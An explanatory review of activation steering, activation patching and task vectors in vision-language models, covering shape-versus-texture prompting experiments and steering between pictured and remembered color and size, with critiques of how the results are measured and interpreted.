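# Steering vision-language models' visual reasoning: what can be controlled and how to test it

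## What steering a vision-language model means

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text, such as an answer to the question "What color is the car?" about a photograph of a street. Some papers call it a multimodal large language model. Steering the model means altering the numbers it computes while answering, without changing the picture, the question or the trained network. Researchers have mostly used steering to shift a model's reliance between the picture and facts learned in training, or to insert a concept that the picture does not contain, such as a cat. Less often, they have used it to shift reliance between two visual attributes, such as shape and texture.

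### From picture to next word

*Seeing or Knowing?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design of a vision-language model, which joins an image encoder, a projector and a language model. The encoder divides the picture into patches and turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers). Developers usually choose an encoder that has already learned to match images with text, such as CLIP or SigLIP. The projector, often a small network of a few layers, converts each patch vector into a vector of the length the language model uses. These converted vectors are the image tokens. The language model receives them in one sequence with the text tokens, which are vectors that represent the words, or pieces of words, in the question.

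Luo, Darrell and Bar (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, call this design late fusion because developers train the encoder and the language model separately and connect them afterwards. In early fusion, developers train one network on both kinds of input from the start. The image encoder can then be very small. In Mantis-Fuyu, an early-fusion model, it is a single linear map that turns raw patches into image tokens. Researchers can intervene on the stack of layers in either design.

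The language model keeps a vector at every position in the sequence. Each layer reads that vector, computes an update and adds it. An activation is the vector at a given layer and position for a particular input. Through attention, each position collects weighted contributions from other positions, in most of these models only from earlier ones. When the image comes before the question, the activations at the image tokens therefore contain no information about the question, and the model combines the two at the later text positions.

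The activation at the last position, after the last layer, determines the next word:

p(next word) = softmax(W h)

Here h is that final activation and W is a table with one row of weights for each word in the vocabulary. Multiplying a row by h, number by number, and summing the products gives that word's score. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the results are positive and sum to 1. If the vocabulary held only "blue" with a score of 2 and "red" with a score of 0, "blue" would get a probability of about 0.88. The program picks a word, usually a probable one, appends it to the sequence and repeats the calculation for the next word.

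### The steering vector and its strength

Steering relies on the idea that a concept corresponds, at least roughly, to a direction in activation space, which researchers call the linear representation hypothesis. It need not hold for every concept or layer. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) bases its case for steering on the weaker claim that the structure is linear enough, often enough, for an intervention to have a predictable effect.

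The commonest way to find the direction is difference-in-means. The researcher collects inputs that contain the concept and inputs that lack it but are otherwise as similar as possible, runs the model on all of them, and records the activation at one layer and position. The average activation with the concept minus the average without it is the steering vector. Deng, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, write this for N pairs of images as

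v = (1/N) Σ [h(x⁺) − h(x⁻)]

where x⁺ is the image with the concept, x⁻ is its partner without it, and h(x) is the activation at the last token. During a later run on a new input, they replace the activation h at the chosen layer with

h + αv

The number α is the steering strength. A negative α pushes the vector away from the concept. The remaining layers process the new vector as usual.

As a toy example, suppose each activation has two numbers. Two pictures of blue objects give the activations (3, 1) and (5, 3), which average to (4, 2). The same objects in other colors give (1, 2) and (1, 0), which average to (1, 1). The steering vector is the difference between the averages, v = (3, 1). A new picture gives h = (2, 2). The steered activation is (5, 3) with α = 1, (3.5, 2.5) with α = 0.5, and (−1, 1) with α = −1. Suppose also that the choice of word is the very next step, and that the first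 number is the score for "blue" and the second is the score for "red". Before steering, each word has a probability of 0.5. The probability of "blue" becomes 0.73 with α = 0.5, 0.88 with α = 1, and 0.12 with α = −1.

At α = 1 the score for "red" also rises, from 2 to 3. This is an off-target effect, a change that steering causes in something it was not meant to change. In a real model, activations hold thousands of numbers and many concepts share them, so Ostermann and colleagues expect steering along one concept's direction to disturb others. The vector v also includes every difference between the two sets of inputs that does not average out. If the blue objects happened to be larger than the rest, v would point partly toward largeness.

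Methods differ in how they build and apply the vector. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) introduced a version for text models, activation addition, that uses the difference between a single pair of contrasting prompts. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) average over hundreds of pairs to reduce noise and add the result at every position after the user's prompt. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), also working on text models, first remove whatever part of the activation already lies along the concept's direction, then add the chosen amount, so that all inputs start from a neutral point rather than from wherever they began, as in plain addition.

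The position where a vector is added also matters, probably more in a vision-language model than in a text-only one. A vector added to the image tokens passes through attention and several more layers before it can affect a word. A vector added to the last text position in a late layer passes through very little further computation, so it may affect the choice of word almost directly.

### Activation patching and task vectors

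Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a model with the matching activation from another run, mainly to find out which parts of the model carry a piece of information. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a procedure for text that transfers easily to pictures. Each test takes three runs, all with the question "What color is this strawberry?" The researcher runs the model on a picture of a blue strawberry and saves the activations, then runs it on a red strawberry for comparison. In the third run, the researcher uses the red strawberry again but overwrites one activation with the saved one. If the answer moves from "red" toward "blue", that activation was sufficient, in this setting, to carry the difference. The researcher then repeats the test across layers and positions. *PatchLens* (2026) uses the same three-run scheme to teach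 the technique to non-experts.

The direction of the swap affects which components a researcher can find. Suppose the model answers "blue" only when two components both carry the color. Inserting the blue-strawberry activation of just one into the red-strawberry run changes nothing, so a researcher might wrongly dismiss both. Inserting a red-strawberry activation into the blue-strawberry run at either component breaks the answer, which shows that both are necessary. If one component alone is enough, inserting "blue" at either one changes the answer, but removing it from one has no effect because the other still carries the color. Heimersheim and Nanda also stress that patching traces only the difference between the two inputs. The test therefore misses components that recognize a strawberry, because they work the same way for both pictures.

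A task vector is an activation that encodes which task a model is to perform. Researchers take it from one run of the model and insert it into another. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) introduced the idea in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*. They give a language model a prompt such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", whose examples imply the task of naming a color. The task vector is the activation at the final arrow, at an intermediate layer. They compute it with a dummy item, "plum", in place of "corn" so that the vector doesn't encode "corn". They then run the model on "Corn →" alone and overwrite the activation at the arrow with the saved vector. The term was used earlier with a different meaning, for directions in the space of a network's weights. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, describe a similar vector extracted from a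 few attention heads, the units that carry out attention within a layer. *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025) extends this approach to vision-language models.

Luo and colleagues take task vectors from text and insert them into the model as it processes pictures. Their tasks include naming a food's color and naming its flavor. Given a picture of a strawberry and no written instruction, the model should output "sweet" with the flavor vector and a color with the color vector. The picture is the same in both runs, so the vector determines which property the model outputs.

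### How these methods differ from prompting and fine-tuning

Ostermann and colleagues sort methods of changing a model's behavior by the place where the change happens. Extending their scheme to activation patching and task vectors gives this comparison:

| Method | What the researcher changes | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The input text | As long as the wording stays in the prompt |
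| Fine-tuning | The network's weights, through further training | Until someone retrains the model or reloads the old weights |
| Steering | Activations, by adding αv | As long as the addition stays switched on |
| Activation patching | Activations, by copying them from another run | One run |
| Task vector | An activation, by inserting one that encodes a task | As long as the insertion stays switched on |

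Prompting needs no access to the model's internals, but its effect can depend on small choices of phrasing. Fine-tuning affects every later use of the model, but it requires training and may damage abilities the model already had. Steering has an adjustable strength, α, which neither of them offers in the same form. Difference-in-means requires only ordinary runs of the model, but steering needs access to the activations, which customers who use a model through a company's website normally lack.

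The contrast between these methods is less sharp than the table makes it look, because changing the prompt or the weights also changes the activations. With any of these methods, a changed answer alone doesn't show what changed inside the model.

### Four changes behind one changed answer

*Pixels Versus Priors* (Golovanevsky, Rudman et al., 2025) recolors pictures of everyday objects, changing the hue but keeping the texture and shading. A blue strawberry made this way is a counterfactual image, one that contradicts the model's prior (the answer the model would give from remembered knowledge, without the image). Suppose a model answers "blue" to "What color is this strawberry?" but answers "red" after steering. At least four different changes could produce the new answer.

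Steering may have changed what the model represents as being in the image. If so, activations that encoded a blue surface now encode a red one, and the error carries into every later computation that uses them. The model should then also mention a red strawberry when describing the picture, and answer yes when asked whether the fruit matches a ripe tomato in color.

It may instead have changed which attribute the answer relies on. In that case, the activations still encode the blue, but the blue no longer influences the answer. The model recognizes a strawberry from its outline and seeds, and answers "red" from its prior. Li and colleagues make a similar distinction between failures of perception, in which the visual evidence is lost or distorted, and failures of utilization, in which the evidence is present but the model does not use it consistently.

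Attribute reliance is how much an answer changes when one visual attribute changes and everything else is held fixed. Suppose a model is asked "What fruit is this?" about the same picture, and the probability of "strawberry" is 0.6 for the blue strawberry and 0.9 for a red one. The answer's reliance on color is then 0.3. If giving the red strawberry the round outline of a blueberry lowers the probability to 0.2, the reliance on shape is 0.7. For this question, the blue strawberry is a cue conflict, an image in which two visual attributes point to different answers, here shape to "strawberry" and color to "blueberry". Steering that swapped the two reliance values would shift reliance from shape to color. This differs from shifting an answer between the picture and the prior, and evidence for one kind of control is not evidence for the other.

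The model may also be answering a different question. The correct answer to "What color are most strawberries?" is "red", whatever the picture shows. If a vector leads the model to process "this strawberry" as "most strawberries", it leaves the content of the picture intact, and the model correctly answers the general question instead of the one asked. This could happen with the steering vectors of Golovanevsky and colleagues, who build them from these two wordings, using the same counterfactual image both times. Since only the wording differs, the vector contains whatever the model computes differently for the two questions. That could be a general switch between relying on the picture and relying on prior knowledge, or little more than the distinction between "this" and "most". This case is hard to separate from attribute reliance, since a model that answers about strawberries in general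 also stops relying on the hue of this one.

Alternatively, steering may only have raised the score of the word "red", in which case it would do the same for a lemon or a blank gray square. This is response bias, a preference for certain answers or answer positions regardless of what the image shows. The toy example above cannot rule it out, because the arithmetic would be the same whether the first number tracked blue surfaces in pictures or only a tendency to write "blue". Multiple-choice questions can also introduce response bias. Panickssery and colleagues build their vectors from prompts that end in the answer letter "A" or "B", and they point out that activations in this format always separate by letter as well as by any difference in the behavior under study. Unless the letters are balanced across the pairs, the average difference will include a push toward one of them.

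A single vector can do several of these things at once, and telling them apart takes further questions and further pictures.

### Why the difference matters for control and auditing

A company might use a vision-language model to grade strawberries and steer it to judge ripeness by color. If steering has increased the model's reliance on color, green fruit should fail and red fruit should pass. If it has only raised the score of the word "ripe", green fruit will pass too, and a trial on ripe fruit alone would not reveal the problem. A vector that changed the model's representation of color could spoil other outputs that depend on it, such as a report on mold. One that changed its representation of the question might stop working when an employee rewords the instruction. All four kinds of steering could look equally good on the examples the company used to choose α. Ostermann and colleagues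 warn that changing a model's behavior does not show that anyone has understood the reasoning behind it.

Auditors can use steering to test whether a model relies on an attribute it should ignore. Cyberey and colleagues consider a bank that uses a language model to label loan applicants as "Good" or "Bad" risks, where gender must not affect the label. The usual test swaps gendered words in the application and compares the outputs, but it can miss a model that infers gender from other details. Their alternative neutralizes or removes the explicit markers of gender, adds a gender vector to the activations at a range of strengths, and measures how much the labels change. If the vector also raises the score of "Bad" for every applicant, the auditor will mistake response bias for a dependence on gender. If the vector barely changes how the model represents gender, the labels will stay the same,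 and the auditor may clear a model that discriminates.

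## Prompting models to judge by shape or by texture

The most direct way to make a vision-language model rely on a different visual attribute is to ask it to. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, using pictures whose shape and texture belong to different objects. Unlike most steering experiments, their test sets two attributes of the picture against each other. Prompting also needs no access to activations, so it is the baseline for any steering vector aimed at shape or texture, and a vector that changes answers no more than a prompt does is hardly worth building.

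### Cue-conflict images and the shape-bias score

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made the pictures for *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, which tested image classifiers. They started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 photographs of textures, such as elephant skin or a mass of bottles. They then used style transfer, an algorithm that redraws one picture with the texture of another, to produce hybrids such as a cat with elephant skin. The shapes and textures come from the same 16 classes: five animals (bear, bird, cat, dog and elephant), five vehicles (airplane, bicycle, boat, car and truck) and six everyday objects (bottle, chair, clock, keyboard, knife and oven). The set has 1,280 images, five for each pairing of a shape class with a texture class. Shape and texture come from the same class in 80 images and conflict in the other 1,200,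 which are called cue conflicts.

Gavrikov and colleagues show a model one picture at a time and ask "Which option best describes the image?" The 16 classes follow as options A to P, with an instruction to reply with the letter only. Shape accuracy is the share of the 1,200 pictures for which the model names the class of the shape, and texture accuracy is the share for which it names the class of the texture. Any other answer is a miss. Two scores follow:

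cue accuracy = shape accuracy + texture accuracy

shape bias = shape accuracy / cue accuracy

A model with a shape accuracy of 48% and a texture accuracy of 32% has a cue accuracy of 80% and a shape bias of 60%. If a new prompt changes the accuracies to 56% and 24%, the shape bias rises to 70% because answers have moved from texture to shape. If the prompt changes them to 48% and 12% instead, the shape bias rises to 80%, even though the model chooses the shape no more often than before. It has replaced some texture answers with wrong ones, and cue accuracy has fallen to 60%.

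Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, tested image classifiers compressed by reducing the numerical precision of their weights. Stronger compression raised shape bias on the cue-conflict images, but the networks also became worse at recognizing both shapes and textures in a cleaner set of images that presents each cue separately. Shape bias is therefore hard to interpret without cue accuracy, and Gavrikov and colleagues report both.

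The fixed order of the options matters less because the picture set is balanced. Each class supplies the shape in 75 of the conflict pictures and the texture in another 75. A model that always answered "cat" would have a shape bias of exactly 50% and a cue accuracy of only 12.5%, and random guessing would give the same figures on average. So response bias and random guessing both move shape bias toward 50%, but they also lower cue accuracy.

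### What models choose without a hint

Shape bias was 96% for ten people who saw each picture for 300 milliseconds under neutral instructions, and 22% for ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. The 19 vision-language models that followed the multiple-choice instructions fell in between, averaging just over 61% and ranging from 47.9% for GPT-4V to 73.8% for InstructBLIP Vicuna-7B. GPT-4V declined to answer about a tenth of the questions, which lowers its cue accuracy but not its shape bias.

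Gavrikov and colleagues also asked models for short captions and used a separate text model to match each caption to the closest class label. The average shape bias was slightly higher, about 64%. On average, 92% of a model's captions named at most one of the 16 classes, although the task didn't require models to choose. Many captions named no class, so the multiple-choice figures are more reliable.

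The gap between people and models may be partly due to the test images. When Kim and colleagues had people classify the cue-conflict images, agreement was only 0.29 for the textures, compared with 0.73 for the shapes, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. People who cannot make out the texture will answer by shape, whatever their preference. It is also uncertain whether classifiers' texture answers come from texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) suppressed one kind of feature at a time. A standard ResNet-50 scored 0.80 without texture but only 0.28 without local shape, the small-scale contours within an object. They suggest that the original experiment picked up a reliance on local shape. The background also affects the result. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision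 Models*, Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2025) removed the texture around the object and left the object unchanged. Shape bias in ordinary classifiers rose about as much as it does after training on restyled images.

These objections weaken the claim that a model at 61% is partway to human vision. They matter less for a comparison of one model under two prompts, because both prompts are tested on the same flawed pictures.

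### Whether the encoder or the language model decides

Gavrikov and colleagues tested whether a model's preference for shape comes entirely from its image encoder. They had the encoders classify the pictures without the language model, by choosing the class name whose vector lay closest to the picture's. Across eleven vision-language models, the full model's shape bias differed from its encoder's by −9.5 to +7.4 percentage points, and four of the differences were statistically significant. Eight of the eleven share one CLIP encoder with a shape bias of 59.8%, and all eight stayed within about 4 points of it. The encoder seems to set the approximate shape bias, which the language model then adjusts.

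Gavrikov and colleagues attribute more influence to the language model, partly because of error consistency, which measures how often two systems fail on the same pictures, corrected for chance overlap. The highest value for a model and its encoder was 78.7%, for InstructBLIP Vicuna-7B, and they conclude that at least 20% of decisions could differ. That overstates the possible difference, because the correction discounts agreement due to chance. The published accuracies imply that this model and its encoder agreed on whether to give the shape answer for about 89% of the pictures.

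Gavrikov and colleagues also examined the probability that a model assigns to each option letter. In the three models that allowed this analysis (LLaVA-NeXT 7B, InternVL-Chat 1.1 and MoE-LLaVA-Phi2), the probabilities of the shape and texture options were nearly all close to 0 or 1. The second most likely option was usually not the conflicting cue. In LLaVA-NeXT 7B, shape and texture were the top two options only 17.7% of the time. They infer that the encoder passes on both cues and the language model then uses only one.

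The data don't fully support this inference. If the runner-up were picked at random from the other 15 options, the top two answers would match the two cues in fewer than 7% of cases. The observed rate is higher, so some trace of the losing cue does reach the output. Softmax also exaggerates modest differences in score. With two options, a lead of 5 gives the higher-scoring one a probability of 0.993. The model can therefore assign nearly all the probability to one letter even if its intermediate activations still encode both cues. Activation patching would be a better test of whether they do.

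### How far prompts moved the answers

Gavrikov and colleagues replaced the neutral question with "Identify the primary shape in the image" or the same sentence with "texture", and kept the list of options. They tested five models: Gemini Pro Vision, Qwen-VL-Max, LLaVA-NeXT 7B and two versions of InternVL-Chat. The shape prompt often had little effect, while the texture prompt shifted answers more. Cue accuracy stayed between 80% and 91% throughout. Synonyms such as "silhouette" and "surface" also shifted the bias in the two models tested with them, so the effect does not depend on one keyword. The InternVL-Chat version with the larger language model was no easier to steer.

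A text model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, then searched for better prompts by repeatedly proposing a wording and receiving the resulting accuracy and shape bias. Its prompts increased texture bias more than the handwritten ones did, and increased shape bias by roughly the same amount. Overall, prompted shape bias ranged from 49% to 72%. That range fits the 23.3-point span reported for InternVL-Chat 1.1, which had a shape bias of 68.3% under the neutral question. If the figures belong to that model, prompts lowered its shape bias by about 19 points and raised it by only about 4.

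The search used the same pictures to choose and score prompts. Gavrikov and colleagues present it as a proof of concept and call the 23.3 points a lower bound, since a better search might find stronger prompts. But the figure is probably too high for these prompts on new pictures, because the search will have favored wordings that happened to suit the original set.

To test whether prompting also works on other attributes, they built 1,200 pictures, each combining 30% of the low spatial frequencies of one image (its blurred layout) with 70% of the high spatial frequencies of another (its sharp edges and fine patterns). They measured low-frequency bias, defined like shape bias. The prompts found by search moved it over a range of less than 6 points in each of two models, and only two of the four shifts were statistically significant.

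Multiplying each published bias by its cue accuracy gives the accuracy for each cue, which shows how much of a shift came from gaining accuracy on one cue while losing it on the other. The shape-texture row below comes from an example conversation with Mixtral in Gavrikov and colleagues' paper. The new prompt in that conversation was about which category the picture resembled in its surface characteristics and patterns. The other rows are the two significant frequency results.

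| Model and aim of the prompt | Accuracy for the favored cue | Accuracy for the other cue | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B, toward texture | Texture: 33.5% → 38.4% | Shape: 49.1% → 39.8% | Shape bias: 59.4% → 50.9% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B, toward fine detail | High frequency: 39.4% → 42.4% | Low frequency: 43.4% → 40.3% | Low-frequency bias: 52.4% → 48.7% |
| InternVL-Chat 1.1, toward coarse structure | Low frequency: 32.1% → 34.9% | High frequency: 60.9% → 55.5% | Low-frequency bias: 34.5% → 38.6% |

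In the texture example, shape accuracy fell by 9.3 points and texture accuracy rose by 4.9, so roughly half of the lost shape answers became answers that matched neither cue. The shape bias would still have fallen to about 54% if texture accuracy had not risen. But confusion alone cannot explain the result, because random guessing would have lowered texture accuracy as well as bringing the shape bias close to 50%. LLaVA-NeXT 7B shifted slightly toward fine detail, with a gain in fine-detail accuracy nearly equal to its loss in coarse-structure accuracy. InternVL-Chat 1.1 lost about twice as much accuracy on fine detail as it gained on coarse structure.

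### Whether the models "see" differently

Gavrikov and colleagues conclude that "we can indeed talk VLMs into seeing the world differently" (VLMs are vision-language models), but they concede that prompting "does not fundamentally change the reliance on the underlying cue". The concession describes the results better, because in the usual design the image encoder receives only the picture, so a new prompt cannot alter what it computes. The prompt can only have changed the later processing in the language model.

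Even there, the experiment cannot distinguish a model that relies more on texture from one that is answering a different question. A model told to identify the primary texture is right to name the texture, as a person would. Synonyms also work, which suggests that the models respond to the instruction's meaning, but this doesn't show whether they would give texture more weight when asked an ordinary question about the object.

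Geirhos and colleagues had run a similar test on people. Ten participants were told to ignore the shape and click on the texture, but their shape bias fell only from 96% to about 70%. Another ten were told to go by shape and answered almost exactly like those given neutral instructions. Gavrikov and colleagues see a similarity to their models, which also had trouble going against their default. The similarity may be superficial, because people had only 300 milliseconds to look and 1.5 seconds to answer. If the textures were as hard to recognize as Kim and colleagues found, participants who tried to follow the texture instruction would often have had only the shape to go on.

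Altering the pictures changed the models' shape bias much more than any prompt did. Heavy random noise, which destroys texture, raised the shape bias of LLaVA-NeXT 7B to 89.5%, while cutting the picture into small squares and shuffling them, which destroys shape, lowered it to 8.4%. Both manipulations reduced accuracy, and beyond a certain strength they remove one cue instead of changing how the model weighs the two. Still, they show that the model can use either cue when the other is missing, and that prompts shift its shape bias over only a small part of this range.

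Training can have large effects too. When Geirhos and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class, its shape bias rose from 22% to 81%. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that using language during training can also push image encoders toward shape. But language does not always have this effect. Gavrikov and colleagues measured a shape bias of only about 21% in a CLIP encoder built on ResNet-50.

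### Newer models and activation steering

The models in this experiment date from 2023 and early 2024, and their successors may respond differently to the same prompts. A search of preprints up to October 2026 found no replication on vision-language models from 2025 or 2026. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026), the most recent test found of one visual attribute against another, uses color words printed in ink of a different color. CLIP and similar models, which do not write answers, tended to follow the word rather than the ink. The paper measures this default preference but does not try to change it.

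The search also found no study that applies activation steering to conflicts between shape, texture and color. The closest experiments, in Golovanevsky et al. and *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026), steer whether the model relies on the picture or on its prior knowledge.

A researcher could compare a steering vector for texture with prompting on the same 1,200 pictures. They would choose the prompt and the steering strength using one part of the set, then score both methods on the rest, with the answer options shuffled. To beat the prompt, the vector would have to convert more shape answers into texture answers without adding misses. It should also do this under the neutral question, "Which option best describes the image?", because a vector that works only when the prompt already mentions texture may only strengthen the instruction.

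## Steering between the image and remembered facts about color and size

Golovanevsky and colleagues steer models to answer with either the color shown in a picture or the remembered color, using recolored objects such as a blue strawberry. On average, steering switched 99.3% of the targeted color answers and 80.8% of the targeted size answers from the remembered value to the one in the picture. But they build the steering vector from two wordings of a question, so it may only change which question the model answers.

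### Pictures that contradict memory

The pictures come from Visual CounterFact, a dataset the team built for this purpose. To find objects with a well-known color, they started with a psychology dataset in which people list the attributes of everyday things, and kept the 190 objects for which at least 30% of participants had named a particular color. GPT-4o supplied typical colors for the classes in two standard image collections, which brought the total to 622 objects. The team then searched for photographs on white backgrounds and had GPT-4o grade them for accuracy and realism. This left 575 objects, of which 218 are animals.

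To choose a false color, the researchers asked LLaVA-NeXT for the color of each object and drew at random from the five common colors it ranked least likely, leaving out any that looked too much like the real one. A segmentation program outlined the object, and they changed the hue inside the outline. LLaVA-NeXT was also one of the three models they tested, so the false colors may contradict its memory more strongly than the other two models' memories.

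For size, GPT-4o estimated the real height and width of each object, and the team paired objects that differ at least tenfold. They pasted each pair into one picture with the relative sizes reversed, so a cherry 250 pixels across might appear next to an 80-pixel squirrel. Both objects touch the same dashed line, so the larger one is less likely to look merely closer. There are 877 of these pictures. Each altered picture, for size or color, is paired with an unaltered version.

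### One picture, two questions

For a picture of a blue strawberry, the questions "What color is this strawberry?" and "What color are most strawberries?" have different correct answers. Golovanevsky and colleagues asked LLaVA-NeXT, Qwen2-VL and Janus-Pro both kinds of question. On the altered pictures, the models answered more than 80% of the "this" questions correctly. They answered only about 38% to 47% of the "most" questions about color correctly, usually because they named the color in the picture.

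Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, repeated the color test on five models. The two teams overlap, and the follow-up uses 469 of the recolored pictures. The questions were "What color is this strawberry here?" and "What color is a strawberry usually?" The first caused little trouble, with at least 86% correct on either kind of picture. The second gave these results:

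| Model | "Usually" question, real color | "Usually" question, false color |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL 2.5 3B | 95.1% | 17.7% |
| Qwen-VL 2.5 7B | 95.7% | 55.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 94.7% | 21.7% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 91.7% | 32.4% |
| PaliGemma 10B | 93.0% | 44.6% |

Within each family the larger model did better, but size is not the only factor, since LLaVA-NeXT 7B scored far below the Qwen model of the same size. The scores on real colors are limited evidence of memory, because a model shown a red strawberry can answer "red" to the "usually" question by reading the color off the picture, as it does when it wrongly answers "blue" for a blue one. A blank or gray picture would better test what the model remembers.

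A model that answers "blue" may have misinterpreted the question rather than failed to recall that strawberries are red. Developers mostly train these models on pictures that match the accompanying text. *VISaGE* (Frank and Allaway, 2025) describes the result as a pragmatic prior, a tendency to treat both the picture and the words as relevant. A model with this prior could interpret "most strawberries" as strawberries like the one shown.

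### How the answer changes from layer to layer

To see when the picture wins, Golovanevsky and colleagues use early decoding, also known as the logit lens. The method applies the output table W to the activation h_ℓ at an earlier layer ℓ, at the last position, as if the computation had finished there:

p_ℓ(next word) = softmax(W h_ℓ)

Repeating this at every layer gives a series of provisional probabilities for "red" and "blue". The team counts a flip when the color that began as less probable overtakes the other.

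With a "most" question and a recolored picture, the remembered color leads at first. The pictured color gains on it in the middle to late layers and, on average, dominates by the end. Among pictures where the lead changed at all, LLaVA-NeXT switched from the remembered color to the pictured one 1.24 times on average and back 0.79 times. With a "this" question, the pictured color takes the lead quickly and rarely loses it.

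In these counts, the remembered color is ahead if "red" has a provisional probability of 0.002 at layer 8 and "blue" has 0.001, even though the activation hardly favors either word. Early decoding also detects a color only once the activation encodes it in the form that the output table can read, so the model may have represented the blue surface many layers earlier, at the image tokens or in another form.

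Activation patching seems to show the opposite order. Lietzow and colleagues ran each recolored picture with both questions and copied the last-position activation at one layer from one run into the other. Copying from the "this" run into the "usually" run changed half of the answers 3 layers earlier than copying in the reverse direction in Qwen-VL 7B, and 19 layers earlier in LLaVA-NeXT 7B. They conclude that visual information arrives first and remembered knowledge overrides it later.

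The two findings are compatible because they come from different measurements on different pictures. Early decoding shows which word the model would produce if it stopped at a given layer, while patching lets the remaining layers run. Lietzow and colleagues also kept only the pictures on which a model answered both questions correctly. For LLaVA-NeXT 7B, these make up at most 21.7% of the set, and the model answers the "usually" question from memory on all of them. Early decoding also covered the "most" questions that the model answered from the picture. Neither method shows when the color first becomes available inside the model, since both examine only the last position.

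### The steering vector and its success rate

To build the vector, Golovanevsky and colleagues save the activation at the last token under each wording, subtract the "most" activation from the "this" activation, and average the differences over N recolored pictures:

v = (1/N) Σ [h(image, "this") − h(image, "most")]

Adding the vector v during a later run pushes the answer toward the picture, and subtracting it pushes the answer toward remembered facts. The team intervenes at several consecutive layers.

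The vector may contain part of the answer as well as the contrast between "this" and "most". When the model follows both wordings, the late activations favor "blue" in one run and "red" in the other. Averaging over many objects reduces the influence of individual colors but may not remove it. Many of the 218 animals are presumably brown, gray, black or white, and the false colors are ones that LLaVA-NeXT rated as unlikely for each object. The vector could therefore include a general response bias toward bright colors over dull ones.

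The averages of 99.3% and 80.8% come from the version published in November 2025. A preprint from May of that year gave lower averages, 92.5% for color and 74.6% for size, with these results for each model:

| Model and task | Moved toward the picture | Layers | Moved toward memory | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT, color | 89.9% | 16–19 | 57.2% | 11–18 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, size | 66.9% | 10–18 | 27.6% | 14–23 |
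| Qwen2-VL, color | 93.6% | 18–21 | 56.8% | 17–22 |
| Qwen2-VL, size | 85.5% | 17–24 | 52.4% | 11–22 |
| Janus-Pro, color | 94.0% | 17–20 | 46.3% | 16–19 |
| Janus-Pro, size | 71.4% | 15–18 | 45.2% | 17–21 |

Steering toward memory worked much less often, with average success rates of 53.4% for color and 41.7% for size. The listed layers are those where the intervention had the largest effect. If the team chose them using the same images it used to measure the success rates, the rates will be somewhat too high for new images.

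These percentages cover only the inputs that the model got wrong before steering, so the starting rate is 0% by construction. A rate of 99.3% is a share of those inputs, not of all 575 color pictures. If the inputs steered toward the picture were "this" questions, there were fewer than 115 per model, because the models already answered more than 80% of those questions correctly. But when Golovanevsky and colleagues plot the activations before and after steering, they steer "most" questions toward the picture and "this" questions toward memory. In that setup, "wrong" can only mean that the model did not give the answer they were steering toward. For steering toward the picture, the percentages would then cover the "most" questions that the model had answered from memory, roughly 220 to 270 pictures. Under either reading, the percentages leave out answers that matched the target before steering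 but not afterwards.

### What happens to attention

Golovanevsky and colleagues also compared how much steering and rewording the question increase attention to the image tokens. Replacing "most" with "this" in color questions raised LLaVA-NeXT's attention to the image by up to 13.1%, while steering raised it by up to 40.0%. The corresponding figures were 12.8% and 21.8% for Qwen2-VL, and 11.7% and 19.5% for Janus-Pro. The researchers conclude that steering reshapes attention more effectively than prompting.

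The comparison favors steering because the vectors added at successive layers accumulate. A vector added at layer 16 is still present at layer 17, where the next one is added. After four layers, even with a steering strength of 1, the total change can approach four times the difference that the wording makes by itself. A threefold effect on attention is therefore unsurprising, and it gives little reason to think that the vector does something different in kind from the word "this".

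More attention to the image also doesn't account for all of the changed answers. In the size task, steering moved 71.4% of Janus-Pro's targeted answers toward the picture, while its attention to the image rose by at most 2.4%. Lietzow and colleagues also found that model families differ in how much their attention shifts. The most important attention heads in Qwen-VL and LLaVA-NeXT attended more to the image under the "this" question and more to the text under the "usually" question. In PaliGemma, the corresponding heads attended to the image about equally under both questions but extracted different information from it.

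### A new question or a new use of the picture

If the vector works like a task vector and only changes the question from one about "most strawberries" to one about "this strawberry", the model should rely more on the picture, and "blue" is the correct answer. The vector would not have changed how the model weighs the picture against remembered facts.

Several results fit this account. Golovanevsky and colleagues reduced the final activations to their two main dimensions and found that steering a "most" question toward the picture moved the activation in nearly the same direction as asking the "this" question. Steering a "this" question toward memory matched the effect of the "most" wording less closely. Steering toward the picture, the easier direction, therefore resembles a change of question, though two dimensions out of thousands can leave out a great deal.

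The success rates also suggest that steering acts like a change in wording, if the team steered "this" questions toward memory, as in the plot. A vector that perfectly turned "this" into "most" should do about as well as the "most" wording, which succeeds 38% to 47% of the time on recolored pictures. Steering reached 46% to 57%. In the other direction, the "this" wording succeeds more than 80% of the time, and steering reached 90% to 94%. In both directions, steering did slightly better than the wording it imitates, as it might if it had the same effect more strongly.

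If the team instead steered "most" questions that the model had answered with the color in the picture, the same 46% to 57% would count against the simplest version of the objection. The word "most" was already in these questions and had not been enough to make the model give the remembered color. The vector would then have had an effect beyond that of the wording, either by amplifying the instruction or by reducing the influence of the picture.

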